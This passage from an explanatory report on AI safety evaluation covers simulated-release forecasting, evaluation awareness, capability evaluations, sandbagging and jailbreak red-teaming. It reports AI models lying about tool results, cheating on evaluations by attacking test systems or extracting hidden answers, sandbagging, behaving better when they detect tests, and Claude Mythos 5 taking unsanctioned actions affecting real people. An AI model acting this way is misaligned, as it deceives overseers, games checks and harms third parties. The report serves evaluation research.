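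The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, with two errors in the comparison figures corrected after the outcomes were known. The first set did not significantly outperform either alternative.

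### How accurate the forecasts were

Simulation was best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts, though this is a small sample. Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the scores stayed at zero while the real rate changed. When Williams and colleagues counted changes of every size, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

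The size of each rate was harder to predict. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
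| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tool results was within 5%, whereas assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of three. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, including eight of the 11 for disallowed content, so a developer who used them to check whether a model was within a limit would need a safety margin.

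Across all 20 behaviours, simulation did no better than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. It was closer on 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for each behaviour was

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies examined and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. If two forecasts are wrong by the same factor, the one for the more common behaviour costs more, roughly in proportion to how common it is. A few frequent kinds of dishonesty therefore decide the average. Simulation's large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled its large gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall. Extremist content became five times as common and hardly affected the result, although a developer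 might care about it more than about calculator hacking.

Simulation predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The first result overstates simulation's advantage, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be. Still, simulation can sometimes show a developer that a new model is worse, which the old rates never can.

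The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer to the real rates than the estimates from challenging prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues do not count it as confirmation because they had corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates over three releases, on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation is probably because some behaviours are consistently a hundred times as common as others, which the old rates would also show.

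The evidence that the audit can find new misbehaviour is thin. Its one success involved calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team found in retrospect that auditing a simulated release would have revealed it. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, as the team had predicted. A new behaviour at the 0.003% threshold would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size. The conclusion that there was none depends on assuming that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times.

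### Where the errors came from

The simulation differed from real use because the conversations came from users of the old model and the new model ran in a copy of the product. To separate the two effects, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own users' conversations. If the rate of misbehaviour differed between those replies and the real ones, the copy caused the difference. If GPT-5.4 behaved differently in its own users' conversations than in those of GPT-5.2's users, the change in conversations caused the difference.

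The copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch it has since fixed. The same model, given similar conversations, misbehaved at quite different rates when the software around it changed, which supports the distinction between a model and a system. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out in some forecasts, so an accurate forecast does not prove that both parts of the simulation were sound.

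If the simulation distorts the old and new models in the same way, the change between them will be more reliable than either rate. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Applying the same proportional rise to GPT-5.2's real rate gives 31.4, which is closer to the actual 39.0 than the published forecast was. However, the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse.

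For a typical behaviour, rates also varied more over time within a single release than they changed from one release to the next. The newest conversations may therefore give the best forecasts, but the pattern is harder to interpret because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

All four releases were versions of GPT-5, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying the results to a model with major new abilities, because people would use it in new ways. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so developers would have to estimate such rates by extrapolation.

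### Simulated tools and public conversations

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or online services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model then compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one and labelled one of them as real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access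 to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that random guessing would give.

The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may miss the same things, and a convincing transcript does not guarantee an accurate forecast. GPT-5.4 itself misbehaved at similar rates in the simulator and in real sessions, which is better evidence. The team also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but does not compare them with later use.

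Outside auditors do not have a developer's private conversations with users, so the team repeated the ChatGPT forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error on the dishonesty categories was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though the difference was not statistically significant. An outsider could use this method to spot a large problem but not to check compliance with a precise limit. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because the WildChat conversations were with OpenAI's.

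### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or signs that it believes it is. Researchers measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it mentions one unprompted, and whether it acts differently as a result. These measures can move in opposite directions. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites trials of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model identified tests correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only disclosures would have suggested that evaluation awareness was falling.

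Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in ordinary tests and in real conversations. The ordinary tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and alignment tests, which check whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. To measure whether the model could detect tests, they gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 the whole transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They used other copies to check the model's reasoning for signs of this awareness.

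| Measure | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model states in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

Exam-style questions and other features of the format often made the tests recognisable. Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork. In the simulated release, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, so replaying real conversations removes most of the clues as well as correcting the mix of inputs. The detection figures may overstate how well a model can detect tests while working, because the detector saw the complete transcript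 and was asked whether it came from a test.

A suspicious task can reveal a test even when the setting is realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They used a simulated workplace modelled on Claude Code, a coding agent. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in it, the models could hardly tell these from AISI's real use of Claude Code. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to tell from real use, despite taking place in the same simulated workplace.

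Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if the same tasks also occur in use, because a model that suspects a test when asked to modify its own successor should do so in a real laboratory too. This is reasonable when the suspicion comes from the task alone, but it doesn't apply to tasks that nobody yet gives to models in real use, which include some of the most dangerous.

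Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. They caution that the result is only initial evidence that these models are not inclined to sabotage, because a model that was inclined to it might act only when confident that it would not be caught.

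Some apparent test detection is only a response to format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models, which are smaller than the leading ones. On a standard set of transcripts, the best model distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. When test-like formatting appeared equally in real and test prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed to recognise tests did about as well as guessing. But even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance, a simple classifier that read their internal activity could still separate test prompts from the rest almost perfectly. A model may therefore represent the difference internally even if it doesn't mention it or answers wrongly.

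### Acting on awareness

Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was significant, so a high detection rate does not show that a model's safety results are wrong. To find out whether they are wrong, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

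Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The models may simply have become more cautious whenever the prompt drew attention to consequences, rather than behaving well because they were being assessed.

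A small experiment on a much newer model found a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving models a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this change to the prompt because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. The added line may also have acted as a hint to follow the rules. If the result holds up, cheating rates in tests that models can easily recognise could be several times lower than the rates in use.

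Developers report some evidence of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in the system cards they publish about testing new models. Anthropic described this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words, and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

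The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card as reporting that 43% of transcripts from an automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that signals inside the model connect its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made.

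cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. That is a serious gap. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and awareness influenced 43% of them in some unknown way. Without the awareness, the misconduct rate could in principle be anywhere from zero to 44%. The true effect is probably far smaller than that range allows, but only an experiment that varies the awareness could show it.

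Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In a July 2026 security exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

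Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So a model's remark that "this is only a test" may not explain its behaviour. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers.

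### Two models that tests cannot tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that when models can recognise tests, passing them cannot establish that a model is safe in general. The argument treats a hypothesis, θ, as an account of how a model would behave in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a set of tests if they give every possible set of results, D, the same probability:

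P(D | θ₁) = P(D | θ₂)

The argument can be laid out as four premises:

1. Evaluators run a finite number of tests and see only the model's behaviour in them.
2. Something that the model can observe differs, at least on average, between tests and use.
3. A model's behaviour can depend on that difference.
4. Evaluators have no other evidence to rule out a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

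A model that behaves well only in tests will pass them just as a model that behaves well everywhere does, so a pass cannot show which of the two the evaluators have. By Bayes' rule, results that are equally likely under both hypotheses leave the odds between them unchanged. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that a model behaves well everywhere, a 9% chance that it fails one interaction in ten, both in tests and in use, and a 1% chance that it behaves well only in tests. After the model passes 100 tests without a failure, the chance that it fails one interaction in ten drops to about three in a million. The chance that it behaves well only in tests rises to 1.1%, and a million more tests of the same kind would not lower it.

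The limit on evidence in the first premise applies to most outside testing, but a developer can also look inside the model, as Anthropic did in its audit. Internal evidence helps only if researchers can interpret it correctly. The detection rates for GPT-5.2 strongly support the second premise for ordinary tests, but much less for replayed conversations. On the third premise, Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when there were explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the signs were only implicit. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. The experiment with Fable 5.2 is better evidence about ordinary training, though it covered only one kind of cheating.

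The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because evaluators seldom start from complete ignorance. They may know how the developer trained the model and how similar models behaved after release. This knowledge can justify thinking that the model is unlikely to behave well only in tests. But the confidence then comes from the background knowledge, so evaluators should defend it with that knowledge rather than with the number of tests the model passed.

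A natural objection is that the argument is too broad, because it would apply to all reasoning from past cases to new ones. However many load tests a bridge passes, the results are consistent with the theory that it will hold during every test and collapse the next day. People still cross bridges, and if evidence had to rule out every such theory, all testing would be worthless.

Engineers have no reason to think that a bridge can tell a test from ordinary traffic, but researchers have measured language models' ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro points out that ordinary statistical inference assumes that the method of measurement does not affect how the data arise. A model that can recognise a test violates that assumption, because the test affects the behaviour it is meant to measure. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions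 tests and reduced pollution during them, so passing more of the same tests would not have shown how much they polluted on the road.

The reply answers the objection only where a model can tell tests from use. If evaluators could remove every clue that a model is being tested, the second premise would fail and they would face the ordinary problem of generalising from a sample. Replayed conversations come close to that for everyday chat. When a test gives a model an opportunity to sabotage its own developer, the task itself remains a clue, so evaluators need evidence from inside the model or from closely watched use, such as a limited public trial.

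## Searching for the worst a system can do

Testing a random sample of ordinary use shows how often a system fails. For the most serious harms, evaluators usually need to know whether anyone could make the system cause the harm at all, so they search for ways to do it. In a capability evaluation, they test whether a model can do a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network. In red-teaming, they look for inputs that make the system fail, for example by getting a forbidden answer past its filters. Because both are searches, the same reasoning applies to their results.

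### What a search can prove

One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, even if it does so unreliably. In April 2026, AISI reported testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a 32-stage simulated break-in to a company's network. The model completed the simulation unaided in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a weakness exists, and s the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the weakness exists is

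p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a system has a weakness, and a search finds none. If the search had a 10% chance of finding a weakness that was there, the probability falls only to 47%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability falls to 9%. Evaluators seldom know how likely a search is to succeed, but they can estimate this by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the searchers find. The estimate will be too high if natural weaknesses are better hidden than planted ones.

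Neither kind of result shows how often something happens in use. GPT-5.5's 2 in 10 is a rate for AISI's attempts under AISI's conditions, and neither it nor a score on a fixed set of attacks depends on what real users do. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards.) That is a large improvement on those requests, but an attacker can choose from the other 8.5%, and Williams and colleagues found that hard prompts were a poor guide to rates in ordinary use.

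### From a threat to a score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure developers generally follow in a capability evaluation. Developers identify ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and hold back the model if it succeeds. Evaluators also need people to compare the model with and rules for scoring it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has examples of every step.

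The threat scenario describes who would cause the harm and how. One of AISI's concerns is a person with no scientific training who uses a model to plan dangerous laboratory work. A test built for that person would help little in judging the risk from a government weapons programme, whose scientists already know most of what they could learn from the model.

Evaluators cannot let anyone carry out the real harm, so they use stand-in tasks. The easiest to run are written questions, and AISI has more than 280 each for biology and chemistry. It also asks models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In cybersecurity, models search for hidden strings of text called flags, in separate puzzles or in a cyber range, a network of computers built to resemble a real target. The security company Irregular also tests models on real software. Irregular's *Assessing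 GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Success on real software leaves much less doubt about whether the ability carries over to real targets, but Irregular has to withhold the details until the flaws are fixed.

Elicitation is the effort spent drawing out a system's abilities. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and surrounding software of one leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as much text processing as the standard one to reach a 25% success rate.

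A score means little without a human baseline. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, so a model that scored 61% would have beaten them. To find out whether a model adds to the danger, though, evaluators have to compare people who use it with people who don't. In an AISI study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would imply a success rate of 54% in the AI group, not the 94% you get by multiplying 20% by 4.7.

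Scoring is the last step. AISI has language models mark protocols out of ten, with a mark below five meaning that the protocol lacks an essential component. It has tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check the marking. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores software ability by task length. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon.

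### The inability argument

When a model fails such tests, its developer may argue that it could not do the dangerous thing in testing and therefore cannot do it in the world. For a model that already exists, the argument needs four premises, most of which Barnett and Thiergart discuss:

1. The evaluators considered every serious way the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail at the real thing.
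3. The evaluators drew out all the ability that matters, and the model was not holding back.
4. Nobody will later make the model much more capable with new tools or further training.

Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of their assumptions. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

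The first premise is hard to meet, even for experts with a system they know well. In late 2026 AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that had been through threat modelling and a security design review, and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, still broke in. If a review of one network can leave unintended routes in, a list of all the ways a general-purpose model could cause harm will probably have gaps too. Barnett and Thiergart think full coverage may be achievable for misuse, because evaluators need to think only of what malicious people would think of. They see no comparable limit for a model acting on its own, which might notice possibilities that no person would.

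The second premise holds only if a model must succeed at the stand-in task to succeed at the real one. AISI's biology results show how it can fail. Models struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, yet the best far outscored experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. A person who could already design the plasmid would get useful help with troubleshooting from a model that had failed the design test. Stand-ins can also be too easy. AISI uses simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and cautions that a model that passes them might still fail outside the laboratory.

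### Whether testers draw out everything

An evaluation can badly understate what a model can do if the testers fail to elicit its abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early case involving GPT-4 Turbo. When the model was first evaluated on one class of software flaw, it exploited 5% of the examples. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

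Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. This is logically correct, but a failure is still informative when the model falls far short. If specialists spend weeks on a model and it cannot manage even the simplest parts of an attack, a criminal is unlikely to get it to carry out the whole attack. Barnett and Thiergart reply that a model that narrowly fails at every part might pick up the missing skills from information supplied while it works. That is a good reason to distrust near misses, but a much weaker reason to distrust complete failures. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities is therefore strongest for models that few people were worried about.

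For misuse, evaluators only need to do better than the likely attackers. Evaluators often have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it up. Evaluators may also lack them from the start. AISI says it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests and does not give them as much computing power as it could, so it may be underestimating what they can do.

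A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for cases where a model reasoned about underperforming without being told to, and found none. That search would have missed a model that did not write down its intention. AISI's other detection method, which uses a model's internal activity, worked well on small models but became less accurate when a larger model did a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures look like honest mistakes, which are more common on harder tasks.

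Training a model on correct solutions can defeat sandbagging, because it trains the model to do the task on which it was deliberately underperforming. But Barnett and Thiergart observe that this works only where people have solutions to train it on. No such solutions would be available for a kind of attack that nobody has discovered.

The fourth premise can fail after the test, even if the evaluators draw out everything the system can do that day. On SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, AISI compared leading models running in basic software with the best agents that outside developers had built on them. In late 2024 the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in basic software did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, so a test of the bare model could understate its later ability by a whole generation. That gap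 has narrowed in AISI's latest data, perhaps because models now need less help or because the benchmark has become too easy. A finding that a system can't do something should therefore have an expiry date and describe the tools the evaluators used.

### Whether warning signs come first

A developer deciding whether to train a larger model can test only the models it has. It therefore looks for precursors, lesser abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. For example, a model would presumably write simple programs before it could hide malicious code in complicated ones. If the precursor is absent, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat larger model and then test again.

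The plan works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is wider than the gap between tests. Suppose the precursor appears at 10 units of training computation and the dangerous ability at 30. A developer that tests at 8, 16 and 32 units sees the warning at 16 and can stop. A developer that tests only at 8 and 32 discovers both abilities at once. Nobody knows the size of the gap in advance, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that there may be none, since a single improvement in training could produce both abilities together. A better method of elicitation could also bring out both at once, without new training.

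The Zero Energy results partially test this premise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt and that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. A developer who had looked only at GPT-5.6 Sol's record of complete break-ins would have had no sign that the Astra models would succeed. But there had been a warning in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, whose simulated network was small and weakly defended. AISI responded by building harder ranges. The easier ability therefore appeared several months before the harder one, but it did not show how soon the harder one would follow.

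### Cheating and inflated results

Every failure of the inability argument makes a model look less capable than it is, but evaluations can also make a model look more capable than it is, such as when it cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. AISI used a language model to check records of its cyber evaluations and found that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that the details of training affect it more than ability does.

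In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning often didn't help, because many cheated without mentioning it. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. It knows of no successful cheating in its published figures, but says it can rule out only the cheating it is able to detect.

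Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

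| How METR scores attempts that involve cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a defect. Counting it as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

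METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it, and detecting such models is a large part of the reason for testing each one. OpenAI also had a legal right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

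METR found the open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar misconduct inside the company and might also notice something worse. This is fair evidence that OpenAI can catch clumsy misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can catch misbehaviour a model conceals. METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to behave much better, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

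### Three ways to attack a safeguard

Red-teamers assume a model has dangerous knowledge and try to extract it. They are most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each one. To find weaknesses, developers can employ experts, run automated searches, or offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting them.

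| Method | What it covers best | Main cost | What it shows if nobody finds anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | New kinds of attack, a few at a time | Skilled working hours | This team failed in the time it had |
| Automated search | Very many combinations of known attacks | Computing and model use | The system resists those kinds of attack |
| Bug bounty | Ideas from people the developer would never have hired | Rewards, and staff to check reports | Little, unless the developer knows how hard people tried |

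The nonprofit FAR.AI used automated search to compare four leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that recombined parts of known jailbreaks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what finding one would cost an attacker. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

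Every model faces the same attacks, so the prices are comparable. But they apply only to someone using FAR.AI's program, and a skilled person could do much better. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI warns that surviving its attacks does not certify a model as secure. GPT-5.6 Sol survived them, for example, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

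Automated search can do more than recombine old ideas. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Developers use automation both to repeat old attacks and to look for new ones. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing and carried out new rounds of automated red-teaming. Re-running old attacks takes little effort and confirms whether repairs still work, but only the new rounds could find a previously unknown weakness.

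### Measuring safeguards in hours

AISI measures the strength of a safeguard by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. In tests concerning biological misuse, this took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. In between, several companies had added further layers of protection, such as monitors that check conversations as they happen.

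Hours are easy to understand, and they relate directly to how much effort an attacker would need. But the 40-fold figure compares two different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public, and had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time someone else spent finding that weakness.

Chance also affects how long a search takes. Suppose the expert searches each system once, and the probability of success stays the same in every hour of a search. Search times would then vary so much that a measured 42-fold difference between two systems would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true difference of anywhere from about 1.1-fold to 1,600-fold. The known improvements to the defences make a large rise plausible, but the number 40 is very uncertain.

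The figure also doesn't apply to safeguards in general. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that safeguards took five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so developers can't expect more capable models to be harder to break.

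Finally, finding a jailbreak can take much longer than using one. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next thousand people may each need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it. Even when the jailbreak works, the answer may be wrong, or too technical for the person who asked.

### When a search may stop

A search for weaknesses has no natural end, so red-teamers have to decide how much effort is enough. They often stop because they run out of money, but that isn't evidence that the system is safe. It is better to decide beforehand how much effort the system should withstand and then search for longer than that. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to test prompts. To show with 95% confidence that a jailbreak takes at least 100 expert hours on average, a team must search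 for about 300 hours without finding one.

The assumption behind that figure is rough, because people learn as they go and run out of ideas. The attackers' total effort matters more than any one attacker's. If a thousand users each spend an hour on a popular chatbot one evening, they put in 1,000 hours. If they were as skilled as the red team, they would almost certainly find a jailbreak that takes 100 hours on average. Most of them are less skilled, but some will share what they learn.

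Past experience also affects the decision. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it would be reasonable to start out 99% sure that the next system has one. By the formula given earlier, if a search with a 90% chance of finding it found nothing, that figure would fall only to 91%. Red-teamers are therefore unlikely to show that no jailbreak exists, and it makes more sense for them to estimate how much effort finding one would take. AISI similarly expects safeguards to delay the point at which dangerous uses become easy and widespread, which gives defenders time to prepare.

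### Predicting abilities before training

Capability evaluations require a model to test, but developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Barnett and Thiergart quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's capabilities "a fun guessing game" in 2023.

OpenAI had by then made some successful predictions. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted the curve

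L(C) = aCᵇ + c

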